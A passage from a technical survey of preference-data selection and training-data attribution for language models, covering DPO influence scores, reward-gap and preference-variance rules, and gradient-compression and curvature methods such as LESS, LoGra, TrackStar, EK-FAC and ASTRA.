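When training starts from the reference model, every implicit gap is zero, so every pair starts with a weight of one half. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that this is true however large a gap an outside judge assigns, so that gap doesn't by itself change the size of the first update. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) considers a simplified case where log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, apart from a normalizing term that cancels between the two responses. The gradient difference is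 then constant, so the pair's contribution to the update keeps the same direction and shrinks as training proceeds. In a deep network, both the weight and the gradient difference change.

### The influence score of a pair

Zhang and colleagues, in their work on preference data, put the DPO gradient into the influence function for both the candidate and the query pairs. With the identity matrix in place of the Hessian, this gives the one-step score of a candidate pair $p$ for a query set of $M$ pairs:

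$$I(p) = \beta^2\,\sigma(-z_p)\; d_p^\top \bar d, \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sigma(-z_j)\,d_j$$

The minus signs of the two gradients cancel, and $\beta^2$ is the same for every candidate. The ranking therefore depends on each candidate pair's weight times its alignment $d_p^\top \bar d$, the dot product of its gradient difference and the query pairs' weighted average gradient difference.

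Alignment requires more than a shared topic. With a single query pair, whose responses have gradients $g'_w$ and $g'_l$, the dot product of the two gradient differences has four terms:

$$(g_w-g_l)^\top(g'_w-g'_l) = g_w^\top g'_w + g_l^\top g'_l - g_w^\top g'_l - g_l^\top g'_w$$

Suppose the query pair contrasts a polite refusal with a rude one. A candidate pair about the same request may closely resemble the query, but if its two responses are equally polite, its alignment may still be near zero because the positive and negative terms cancel. A pair about cooking whose chosen response is more polite than the rejected one could score higher.

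Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the signs of both $d$ and $z$. If the correctly labelled pair has alignment $a$ and gap $z$, its score is $\sigma(-z)\,a$, and the mislabelled version scores $-\sigma(z)\,a$. The second score is $e^z$ times the size of the first. At a gap of 2, a wrong label therefore does about seven times as much harm as a right label does good.

The same weights apply within the query set, so a query pair with a gap of −4 counts about 55 times as much as one with a gap of 4. The heavier weight is reasonable if the model is wrong about the pair, but if the annotator was wrong, a few bad labels can skew the whole query direction. Zhang and colleagues doubt that any such query set is fully reliable, because preferences are subjective and annotators differ. They therefore discard the pairs with the highest influence scores as well as the lowest, and they support this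 choice with training experiments.

### What the reward-gap rules measure

Four reward-gap rules cover most of the proposals:

| Rule | Quantity | Which to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Large external gap | Reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, from a separate reward model | Highest |
| Small implicit gap | The gap $z$, from a model's own probabilities | Lowest |
| Combined gap | Size of the external gap minus size of the implicit gap | Highest |
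| Preference variance | Variance of $\sigma(\text{gap})$ over pairs of responses to one prompt | Highest |

The definitions differ in how they treat negative gaps. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which proposed the combined gap, takes the absolute values of both gaps. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* ranks pairs by the signed implicit gap, so a gap of −5 comes before a gap of 0. Using absolute values would reverse that order.

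### The case for large gaps

The simplest argument for choosing pairs with large reward gaps is that they should contain few wrong labels, which harm training. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator picks the better response 50 per cent of the time at a true reward gap of 0, 88 per cent at a gap of 2 and 98 per cent at a gap of 4.

This argument depends on the reward model being right. Huang and colleagues show a pair from a widely used dataset in which the reward model gave the incorrect answer a reward 6.2 higher than the correct one. At face value, a gap of that size would make the label 99.8 per cent reliable. Strict thresholds also exclude many pairs. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* measured the gap as a difference in scores on a grading rubric, and raising the minimum from one to five cut the selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815.

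In *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that large gaps also speed up convergence. For a simplified softmax model, they prove an upper bound on the smallest gradient that a DPO run reaches within a given number of steps. The bound is lower when more of the response pairs have both a large true preference margin and a large implicit gap. A constant in the bound contains $\sigma(z)\sigma(-z)$, the curvature of the DPO loss as a function of the gap. This curvature falls from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to about 0.10 at a gap of 2, and gradient descent can make steadier progress when the loss curves less.

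The final step, from this bound to a sampling rule, has an error as printed. The theorem has large-gap pairs sampled at $\mu$ times their uniform rate, with $\mu$ restricted to between 0 and 1. Within that range the pairs become rarer and the bound gets worse, so the conclusion requires $\mu > 1$. Even with that correction, the theorem concerns how soon the training gradient becomes small. A pair with a large positive implicit gap has a small gradient from the start, because the model already separates its two responses. Fast convergence on such pairs may just mean that the model had little left to learn from them.

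Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, offer a different explanation of why large gaps help. If the chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

This result doesn't require annotators to follow the Bradley-Terry model. Some contrast between the two distributions is necessary, because if they are identical, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the model stays at the reference. Pan and colleagues argue that once there is enough contrast, making the rejected responses worse changes little, because it mostly changes $\pi_l$ where $\pi_w is already small and the ratio is low anyway. They think large gaps help mainly because pairs with large gaps tend to have better chosen responses.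 The gap doesn't measure that quality directly, since two excellent responses can differ by as much as two poor ones.

### The case for small gaps

The argument for small implicit gaps comes from the DPO gradient, whose length is $\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\lVert d\rVert$. Among pairs with $z \geq 0$, the weight $\sigma(-z)$ is highest at $z = 0$, so *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* concludes that the pairs with the smallest gaps give the strongest learning signal. It also argues from information theory that the entropy of the model's predicted preference falls from 1 bit at a gap of 0, where the model rates both responses equally, to about 0.53 bits at a gap of 2.

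The two arguments lead to different conclusions when the gap is negative. Entropy falls again as the gap moves below zero, while the weight keeps rising towards 1. The paper sets negative gaps aside as undesirable because they reverse the annotator's preference. But its selection rule ranks the pairs with the most negative gaps first, and these include the worst mistakes of both the model and the annotators.

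The gradient's length depends on both the weight and $\lVert d\rVert$. If two responses are nearly identical, their gap and $\lVert d\rVert$ are both close to zero, so the pair hardly moves the model. A small gap implies a large gradient only among pairs whose gradient differences have similar lengths.

Another difficulty is choosing which model's gaps to measure. The weight in the derivation depends on the gaps of the model being trained, which are all zero at the start of DPO and so can't rank the pairs. The paper measures gaps with a model that has already had preference training, then uses the selected pairs to train a different target model. The gaps may still show which pairs are difficult in general, but the gradient argument no longer applies directly, because the target model initially gives all those pairs the same weight. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by training the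 target model briefly before they measure its gaps.

They also give a reason to expect the opposite relation between implicit gap and influence. Training on a pair widens its gap, and training on the query set would widen the gaps of similar pairs. A pair that already has a large positive gap may therefore have a gradient difference that points the same way as the query's. In their measurements, influence did rise with implicit gap. The formula allows this because a pair with a larger gap has a lower weight but may have higher alignment. Which effect is stronger depends on the data and the model.

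### Combining the two gaps

The arguments for large external gaps and small implicit gaps are compatible, and the influence score shows how they fit together. Suppose a label is correct with probability $P$, and the pair has alignment $a$ and implicit gap $z$ when correctly labelled. Averaging the scores of the right and wrong labels gives

$$P\,\sigma(-z)\,a - (1-P)\,\sigma(z)\,a = \big(P - \sigma(z)\big)\,a$$

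If the external gap $e$ is accurate and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, then $P = \sigma(e)$ and the average weight is $\sigma(e) - \sigma(z)$. This weight is largest when the external gap is large and the implicit gap $z$ is small or negative, and it is zero when the two gaps are equal. Pan and colleagues prove a related result about single responses: DPO makes a response more probable when the data favours it more strongly than the model currently predicts, and less probable when the data favours it less strongly than predicted.

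Huang and colleagues derived a similar rule from the closed-form solution of the objective, under which a fully trained model's implicit gap equals the true reward gap. The remaining distance is then $e - z$. They rejected this difference because it gives high scores to pairs like the mislabelled one above. The language model had judged that pair correctly, with an implicit gap of −5.5, so the difference was 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average. Subtracting absolute values instead gives 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below that score's average of about 1.3.

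However, the absolute values also give a low score to a correctly labeled pair that the model gets confidently wrong, although such a pair has the most to correct. The ranking also depends on $\beta$, which multiplies the implicit gap. It approaches the external-gap ranking as $\beta$ approaches zero, and the small-implicit-gap ranking as $\beta$ grows. At the first step of DPO from the reference model, all implicit gaps are zero, so the combined gap equals the size of the external gap.

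### Three pairs, three rankings

All the rules based on the gaps of a pair lack the alignment $a$. A gap can determine how strongly a pair is weighted, but it contains no information about the direction of the update relative to the query set. Take three pairs, and suppose for simplicity that the external and implicit gaps agree. With shared constants dropped, the influence score is the weight times the alignment:

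| Pair | Gap | Weight | Alignment | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | −1 | −0.50 |
| B | 2 | 0.12 | 3 | 0.36 |
| C | 1 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.54 |

Ranking by smallest gap puts A first, ranking by largest gap puts B first, and ranking by influence puts C first. A does considerable harm because a small step on it should raise the query loss and its weight is the highest of the three. B points most strongly in the direction that lowers the query loss, but its weight is low because the model has already learned most of what it can from the pair.

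C's middle-sized gap is not the reason it ranks first. If A and C swapped alignments, A would score 1.00 and C −0.27, and the smallest-gap rule would make the best choice. If B's alignment were 6 instead of 3, B would score 0.72 and the largest-gap rule would make the best choice. With the gaps fixed, any ranking is possible, depending on the alignments. The influence ranking also changes during training. At the first update, every weight is 0.5, so the same alignments would have given scores of −0.5 for A, 1.5 for B and 1.0 for C, putting B first.

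A reward-gap rule can still select well if alignment varies little across the pool, or if it varies with the gap. The first condition is plausible when the query set represents preferences in general and comes from the same source as the candidates, but much less so when the query set represents one narrow behaviour and the pool covers many.

### Preference variance and its bound

Preference variance scores prompts instead of pairs. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, define it as

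$$\text{PVar}[x] = \operatorname{Var}_{y_i,\,y_j\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_i)-\hat r(x,y_j)\big)\big]$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward and the model generates both responses independently. In practice they generate five responses to each prompt, score them with an external reward model and average the squared distance of each pair's preference probability from ½. (The mean is always ½, because each pair counts in both orders.) The maximum is 0.25. A question such as "Are you an AI assistant?" gets nearly the same answer every time and has a low variance. A request for help with hacking a computer may bring refusals and instructions, and so has a high one.

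The measure depends on more than the largest reward gap between two responses. Three responses with rewards 0, 0 and 2 give a variance of about 0.10, and rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give about 0.08, although the largest gap is 2 in both cases.

The theorem of Guo and colleagues bounds the length of a prompt's DPO gradient:

$$\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)\rVert \;\le\; 8\,\beta\,L\,\gamma\;\,\text{PVar}[x]^{1/3}$$

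Here $L$ is the maximum response length and $\gamma$ limits how fast the network's outputs can change with its parameters. The proof splits response pairs according to whether their preference probability lies within a distance $c$ of ½. For pairs within that distance, the weight is ½ plus a small deviation. The ½ contributes nothing on average, because swapping the two responses reverses the gradient difference and both orders are equally likely. The deviation contributes at most $4\beta L\gamma c$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its mean, shows that the remaining pairs make up at most a share $\text{PVar}/c^2$ of the total, and they contribute at most $4\beta L\gamma\,\text{PVar}/c^2$. The sum of these two bounds is smallest at $c = (2\,\text{PVar})^{1/3}$, which gives a constant of about 7.56 that Guo and colleagues round up to 8.

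The ½ cancels only if both responses come from the model without labels. Real preference data has labels, and the chosen response always comes first in the difference. Theorem and practice differ most at the first update from the reference model. All implicit rewards are then zero, so every prompt has zero preference variance and the theorem gives a gradient of zero. But each labelled pair has a weight of one half and still produces an update. The theorem therefore bounds an average over unlabelled pairs of responses to a prompt, and the gradient of a particular labelled pair can exceed that bound.

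A second theorem covers the practical version, in which an external reward model scores responses from the initial model. Its bound adds error terms to the variance to account for disagreement between the implicit and external rewards, errors in the reward model, and changes in the model's responses during training. The disagreement term is twice the largest difference between the two rewards on any response. A difference of only 0.125 adds 0.25, equal to the maximum possible variance, and the bound is then of little use for identifying prompts with small gradients.

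Where the bound applies, it can justify dropping prompts with very low variance but not preferring those with high variance, because raising an upper limit on the gradient's length doesn't make the gradient longer. The limit also changes slowly because it depends on the cube root of the variance, so reducing the variance from 0.25 to 0.01 lowers the limit by a factor of only about 2.9. A long gradient doesn't always help either, since one that points away from the query direction raises the query loss faster than a short one would, as pair A's high weight did in the example.

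Unlike a pair's influence score, preference variance can be computed before anyone has said which response is better, so it can help to decide which prompts to send to annotators.

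## Compressing gradients and curvature

The scores described so far are hard to compute at scale because each gradient is as large as the model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes per entry, one gradient takes 14 GB, and the gradients of 200,000 candidates take 2.8 petabytes. (A preference pair takes no more space than a single response, because its gradient difference is one vector.) Compressing each gradient to 8,192 numbers reduces the total to about 3.3 GB. The Hessian would take about 98 exabytes, so influence functions need an approximation that avoids storing it in full.

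Someone with a single query gradient doesn't need to store the candid

gradients. They can compute each one, take its dot product with the query gradient and delete it. But every new query then requires another backward pass over the entire pool, so storing compressed gradients is most useful when one pool serves many tasks.

### LESS, step by step

The LESS algorithm of Xia and colleagues shrinks gradients in two ways, with LoRA and with random projection. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each weight matrix and trains a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an addition of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the gradient needs entries only for those. In the 7-billion-parameter model that Xia and colleagues used, the LoRA gradient was less than 2 per cent of the size of the model. The algorithm runs as follows:

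1. Train the model with LoRA for four epochs on a random 5 per cent of the pool. Save a checkpoint after each epoch, along with Adam's running averages.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the LoRA gradient of every candidate and convert it into the step $\Gamma$ that Adam would take.
3. Multiply each of these vectors by a random matrix that shortens it to 8,192 numbers, and store the result.
4. Compute plain LoRA gradients for the query examples at the same checkpoints, shorten them with the same matrix, and average them within each subtask, such as each subject in MMLU.
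5. At each checkpoint, take the cosine between the candidate's vector and the subtask's average. Add up the four cosines, weighted by the learning rate of each epoch.
6. Give the candidate its highest total across the subtasks, and keep the top 5 per cent of candidates.

In symbols, with $\bar g_{j,i}$ for the shortened average gradient of subtask $j$ at checkpoint $i$ and $\tilde\Gamma_i(p)$ for the shortened Adam step on candidate $p$, the score is

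$$\max_j\ \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i\, \cos\big(\bar g_{j,i},\ \tilde\Gamma_i(p)\big)$$

The selected data can then train a different model, including a larger one. Because selection uses the maximum across subjects, an example can qualify by helping with a single subject, and any harm it does to the others doesn't count against it. The Adam conversion must come before the projection because Adam rescales each entry separately and the projection mixes the entries.

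Storing gradients for 270,000 candidate examples at four checkpoints takes 17.7 GB, at two bytes per number. Computing them took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, but after that, scoring all the candidates for a new task took less than a minute.

Xia and colleagues also measured what some of these steps contribute. Models trained on randomly chosen data averaged 46.0 over three benchmarks, and models trained on data selected by LESS averaged 49.3. With one checkpoint instead of four, the average was 47.8. Without the warm-up run, it was 46.2, hardly better than random selection. That version also had to use plain gradients, because Adam's averages from pretraining weren't available, so the missing warm-up may not explain the whole drop. A warm-up on the full pool raised the average to 50.5, but it requires the long training run that selection is supposed to avoid.

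A LoRA gradient covers only the changes that the small added matrices can make. This suits a model that will also be trained with LoRA, as the final models of Xia and colleagues were. For full fine-tuning, the LoRA gradient is a further approximation.

### Why random projection roughly preserves dot products

Let $R$ be a matrix with $d$ rows and one column per parameter, and let each entry be $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ at random. Multiplying a gradient by $R$ leaves $d$ numbers, one for each row. For two gradients $a$ and $b$, the product of the numbers from row $k$ is

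$$(r_k^\top a)(r_k^\top b) = \sum_i \sum_j r_{ki}\, r_{kj}\, a_i\, b_j$$

When $i = j$, the random signs cancel and the term is exactly $a_i b_i/d$. When $i \neq j$, the two signs are independent and the term averages to zero. Each row contributes $a^\top b/d$ on average, so the $d$ rows sum to $a^\top b$ on average.

The terms with $i \neq j$ still add noise. For vectors of length 1, its standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.011 for $d = 8{,}192$ and 0.031 for $d = 1{,}024$. This doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so a larger model's gradients need no more dimensions for the same accuracy. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma shows that a number of dimensions proportional to $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to keep all the distances among $n$ vectors within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$. Dot products follow from lengths and distances because $a^\top b = \tfrac12(\lVert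 a\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2 - \lVert a-b\rVert^2)$.

The noise is small compared with the vectors' lengths, but not necessarily with their dot product. A true cosine of 0.3 will usually come out between 0.28 and 0.32, but one of 0.005 may well come out negative. Among 200,000 candidates, about a dozen will be off by more than 0.044. If most true cosines in the pool are close to zero, some candidates will rank near the top because of the random matrix. Xia and colleagues found that every vector size they tried from 1,024 numbers upwards beat random selection, and that larger sizes worked better.

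### LoGra: projecting inside each layer

For a model with 7 billion parameters, a random matrix with 8,192 rows would take 115 TB to store. Software can generate the entries as it needs them, but it still has to multiply the gradient by the matrix. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) point out in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that this multiplication usually takes more computation than the backward pass that produced the gradient.

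Their method, LoGra, uses the fact that layer gradients have a simple structure. A linear layer multiplies an input vector $x_t$ by its weight matrix at every token $t$. If $\delta_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at that token, the gradient for the weight matrix is $\sum_t \delta_t x_t^\top$. LoGra puts a small matrix on each side:

$$P_o\Big(\sum_t \delta_t\, x_t^\top\Big)P_i^\top = \sum_t (P_o\,\delta_t)(P_i\,x_t)^\top$$

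The right-hand side shortens the two vectors before multiplying them, so the full gradient never has to be formed. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, shortening each vector to 64 numbers gives a result with 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. The two small matrices that do this have about 524,000 entries between them, while an ordinary random matrix with the same output size would have 69 billion. For a whole model of 8 billion parameters, Choe and colleagues put the sizes at 1 GB and 128 TB. *GraSS* (2025) reduces the work further by keeping only some of the entries and then applying a projection matrix that is mostly zeros.

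### Projection and the inverse Hessian

An influence function computed from compressed gradients also needs a compressed Hessian, so the score becomes $(Pg_q)^\top(PHP^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}(Pg_p)$. Researchers often justify this compression with the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lemma isn't enough, because the projection changes the matrix before the inversion.

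Without damping, they prove, the compressed score can be reliable for all gradients in the curved directions only if the number of dimensions is at least the rank of the curvature matrix. In a large network the rank is roughly the number of training examples, so 200,000 examples would need about 200,000 dimensions. With damping, the requirement depends instead on the effective dimension,

$$d_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{h_j}{h_j+\lambda}$$

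where $h_j$ is the curvature in direction $j$. A direction with curvature far above $\lambda$ counts as almost 1, and a much flatter one counts as almost 0. Suppose that 100 directions have a curvature of 1, a million have a curvature of 0.0001, and the damping is 0.1. The rank is 1,000,100, but the effective dimension is only about 1,090.

Damping therefore makes the score easier to compress, but it also moves the ranking closer to that of the plain dot product. The theorem's error bound grows with the square root of each gradient's undamped influence on itself, not with the score being estimated, so the estimated score of a candidate with little influence on the query may have a large error relative to its true score.

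### TrackStar: curvature from compressed gradients

The plain dot product uses the identity matrix in place of the Hessian, so it needs no storage for curvature and no extra pass over the data, but it ignores curvature.

TrackStar, a method by Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, estimates curvature from the compressed gradients themselves. They used it to find which of 365 million web passages had influenced the factual statements of a model with 8 billion parameters. TrackStar first divides each entry of a gradient by its typical size, which the optimizer has already recorded. A two-sided projection like LoGra's then shortens the gradient to 65,536 numbers, in 16 blocks of 4,096. For each block, TrackStar adds up the products of the compressed gradients with themselves:

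$$R = \sum_i \tilde g_i\, \tilde g_i^\top$$

$R$ has large values in directions where many examples have large gradients. Multiplying each compressed gradient by $R^{-1/2}$ shrinks its components in those directions, and the score is the cosine between the resulting vectors.

Fitting $R$ takes one pass over the data. The 16 blocks have 268 million entries in total, while a single matrix covering all 65,536 numbers would have 4.3 billion. The smaller matrix leaves out any link between blocks, and TrackStar also loses whatever the projection removed. The compressed gradients for the 365 million passages take up 87 TB, much more than the curvature matrix.

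Chang and colleagues also mix in a second matrix, computed from the queries. Their queries shared templates such as "is located in the following country", and without the second matrix many of the top results merely resembled the template.

Chang and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by taking one training step on each of the top ten sentences for a query and measuring the change in the probability of the correct answer. The average rise was 0.35 per cent with plain dot products and 0.65 per cent with cosines. Adding the optimizer's rescaling to the cosine gave 0.71 per cent, adding $R$ instead gave 0.85 per cent, and adding both gave 0.87 per cent, so the two corrections evidently have much the same effect. The gain from the cosine is more surprising, because a dot product should better predict the effect of a single step. They conclude that the normalization removes noise.

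### K-FAC and EK-FAC: curvature from two small matrices per layer

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the Gauss-Newton Hessian of the model itself, not of its compressed gradients. For a model that outputs token probabilities, this Hessian is the average product of gradients with themselves, provided that the labels come from the model's own predictions instead of the training text. K-FAC treats the layers as independent. Within a layer, the gradient at one token is the product of $\delta$ and $x$, so K-FAC stores one average for each:

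$$A = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top], \qquad G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S$$

The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. To invert the product, we only have to invert the two small matrices. If the query gradient for the layer is written as a matrix $V$, the inverse Hessian times the gradient is $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, the exact block would have about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have 33.6 million.

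This shortcut is exact only if inputs and output gradients vary independently. Suppose a layer has one input $x$ and one output with gradient $\delta$, and both are 2 on half the tokens and 0 on the other half. The true average of $x^2\delta^2$ is 8, but K-FAC multiplies the separate averages of $x^2$ and $\delta^2$ and gets 2 × 2 = 4. If instead $x$ is 2 where $\delta$ is 0, and 0 where $\delta$ is 2, the true average is 0 and K-FAC still gives 4.

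EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) partly fixes this. It keeps K-FAC's directions and makes a second pass over the data to measure the actual curvature along each one. It gets both toy cases right. In a real layer, the directions may be wrong, and EK-FAC ignores any interaction between them. It also stores one more number per weight, which brings total storage to three times the number of weights for a square layer, or 5.25 times for a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs.

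| Approximation | Storage for curvature | Passes to fit it | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | None | 0 | All curvature |
| TrackStar | One 4,096 × 4,096 matrix per block of layers | 1 | Links between blocks; whatever the projection removed |
| K-FAC | Two small matrices per layer | 1 | Links between layers; dependence between inputs and output gradients |
| EK-FAC | The same, plus one number per weight | 2 | Links between layers; interactions between K-FAC's directions |

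K-FAC and EK-FAC approximate the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which itself omits the curvature of the network's outputs as a function of its parameters. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) warns that this curvature may matter for influence functions, even though optimizers work well without it. In networks with piecewise-linear activations, it consists entirely of interactions between layers, so a method that treats layers as independent would omit it anyway.

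In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They had to simplify further by treating tokens as independent when fitting $A$ and $S$ and by leaving out the attention layers, which combine information across tokens. They covered only the MLP layers, which process each token separately. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that leaving out attention in a very small language model lowered the accuracy of the estimates from 0.612 to 0.523 and cut the time to compare a pair of examples by about a quarter.

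Once EK-FAC had reduced the compute needed for the inverse Hessian, computing the candidates' gradients became the bottleneck. Grosse and colleagues estimate that searching a whole pretraining corpus for one query would take as much compute as pretraining. One remedy was to search only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this excludes examples related to it in meaning but not in wording. The other was to multiply the query gradients by the inverse Hessian and then compress them into matrices of rank 32. Hundreds of compressed query gradients fit in memory together, so each candidate's gradient has to be computed only once for all those queries.

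Choe and colleagues compared EK-FAC with LoGra on an 8-billion-parameter model and a billion tokens of text. EK-FAC stored 89 GB and LoGra stored 3.5 TB. EK-FAC scored only about 12 candidate-query pairs per second, because it recomputed the candidates' gradients for every batch of queries, while LoGra scored 79,000. But LoGra handled 256 queries at a time and EK-FAC only four. With four queries at a time, LoGra scored about 1,600 pairs per second, which made it 131 times as fast as EK-FAC instead of roughly 6,500 times. The difference matters even less when selecting data with one average query gradient, because EK-FAC then needs only one pass over the candidates.

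### Selecting layers instead of projecting

Another way to shorten a gradient is to keep only the entries for some layers. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, compared this with random projection on a model of 1.2 billion parameters and 988 of its fine-tuning examples. They had another language model paraphrase each example, then compared the paraphrase's gradient with the gradients of the original and four similarly worded examples. A method succeeded if the original had the highest cosine similarity to the paraphrase, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. In a harder version, the 1.2-billion-parameter model wrote its own answer to the paraphrased prompt, and the test used the gradient of that answer.

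The model has 113 weight matrices. A greedy search started with none and repeatedly added the one that most improved accuracy.

| Gradient used | Paraphrased answer | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 0.993 | 0.218 |
| Best selection of matrices | 0.998 | about 0.36 |

The best selection in the paraphrase test used less than 5 per cent of the parameters. Random projection reproduced the full gradient's cosines almost perfectly at 1 per cent of the size, so it also reproduced the full gradient's failures. Hinterleitner and colleagues conclude that some layers add noise and that copying the full gradient is the wrong goal for this task.

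The evidence for selection is weaker than it looks in the table. The gap in the paraphrase test is about five examples out of 988. The greedy search also chose matrices by their accuracy on the same examples used for the reported figures, which gives it an advantage over a random matrix with nothing to tune. In the harder test, the model's new answer may differ so much from the original answer that the original example isn't the most influential one. The test also involved no training, so it can show that a compressed gradient fails to match a paraphrase to its original, but not that it predicts the effect of an update.

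The running times also need to be compared with care. Selection took about 4 hours and the projections more than 900, but 1 per cent of this model's gradient is 12 million numbers, about 1,500 times as many as LESS keeps, and the projections didn't use LoGra's shortcut.

### Better inverse-Hessian products

EK-FAC's errors don't shrink with more computation. The older alternative is an iterative method, which starts from $r_0 = 0$ and repeats

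$$r_{k+1} = r_k - \alpha(G+\lambda I)\,r_k + \alpha\, g_q$$

until $r$ settles at $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_q$. This can take thousands of iterations, because flat directions converge slowly. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a direction with damped curvature 1 reaches 99.9 per cent of its final value in ten iterations. A direction with curvature 0.01 reaches 5 per cent, and needs about 460 iterations to reach 90. Stopping early therefore acts like extra damping.

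*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* combines the two approaches in ASTRA, which multiplies each correction by EK-FAC's approximate inverse to even out the speeds. The first iteration can reproduce EK-FAC's answer, and later ones remove its errors, usually in fewer than 200 iterations. When models were retrained on random halves of the data, ASTRA's predictions had a rank correlation with the actual results of around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over several models. The largest gain was for a convolutional image network, where ASTRA with averaging reached 0.6 and EK-FAC 0.25. EK-FAC makes additional assumptions for convolutions, so language models may gain less. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the inverse by estimating how losses vary together over a distribution of parameters near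 the trained model.

The ASTRA experiments also showed that low-curvature directions matter a good deal, because keeping only the high-curvature directions made the predictions worse. This seems to conflict with compression methods that keep only high-curvature directions, including one version of LoGra, which beat random projection on two image tasks but not on GPT-2. The effective dimension may explain part of the conflict. The ASTRA experiment used a damping of only 0.0001, at which even fairly flat directions count almost fully, and heavier damping would have made them less important.

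In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) choose projection directions from the training gradients after adjusting them for curvature. To save space, they store only the sign of each projected value, plus one scale for each weight matrix. This fits about 131,000 signs into 16 KB, which would otherwise hold 8,192 16-bit numbers. On models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, their method used less than 16 KB per example and reproduced the rankings of uncompressed EK-FAC about as well as rival methods that used over 100 times the space. On GPT-2, where retraining was practical, it predicted the results of retraining better than rivals that used 16 times the storage.

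## Cheaper stand-ins for the full gradient

Compressed gradients take less space, but computing each one still takes a forward and a backward pass. The backward pass needs roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass, and more memory, because the software must keep every layer's outputs until the backward pass uses them. Several methods therefore estimate the score from forward passes alone, compute gradients on a smaller model, or compute them less often.

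### Output-layer gradients

At each position $t$, the layers of a language model produce a vector $h_t$, called the hidden state. The output layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities $\pi_t$. In LESSER, Zhang and colleagues use only the gradient for $W$:

$$g_p = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\pi_t - e_{y_t})\,h_t^\top$$

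The vector $e_{y_t}$ has a 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere, so $\pi_t - e_{y_t}$ is the prediction error. In supervised fine-tuning, the weights $\alpha_t$ select the response tokens.

This is the same product of output gradient and input that LoGra uses for every linear layer. Here the input is the hidden state, and the output gradient is the prediction error, because the derivative of $-\log \pi_t[y_t]$ with respect to the logit of token $i$ is the probability of token $i$, minus 1 if $i$ is the correct token. Both are known at the end of the forward pass. The gradients of earlier layers need a backward pass because those layers affect the loss through all the layers after them, whereas only the softmax comes after $W$.

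For example, if a model with a three-token vocabulary gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second token is correct, the prediction error is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). For two tokens with errors $r$ and $r'$ and hidden states $h$ and $h'$, the dot product of the gradients is

$$(r^\top r')\,(h^\top h')$$

It is large when the model makes similar mistakes in similar contexts. RDS+, a selection method that compares only hidden states, does not measure whether the mistakes are similar.

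To save space, LESSER shortens each error vector to 64 numbers and each hidden state to 128 before multiplying them, much as LoGra does inside each layer. The result has 8,192 numbers per example, as in LESS.

Zhang and colleagues compared the computation LESS and LESSER need for Llama-2-7B and a pool of 197,196 examples. LESS needed 9.7 times as many operations as LESSER and 17.8 times as much extraction time, about 56.2 hours on one A100 GPU compared with 3.2. Both times are extrapolated from 10,000 examples. Much of the difference comes from LESSER using one checkpoint where LESS uses four. Compared with a single LESS checkpoint, LESSER was 4.4 times as fast. These figures exclude the warm-up run that LESS needs and LESSER doesn't.

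### Different examples, similar batches

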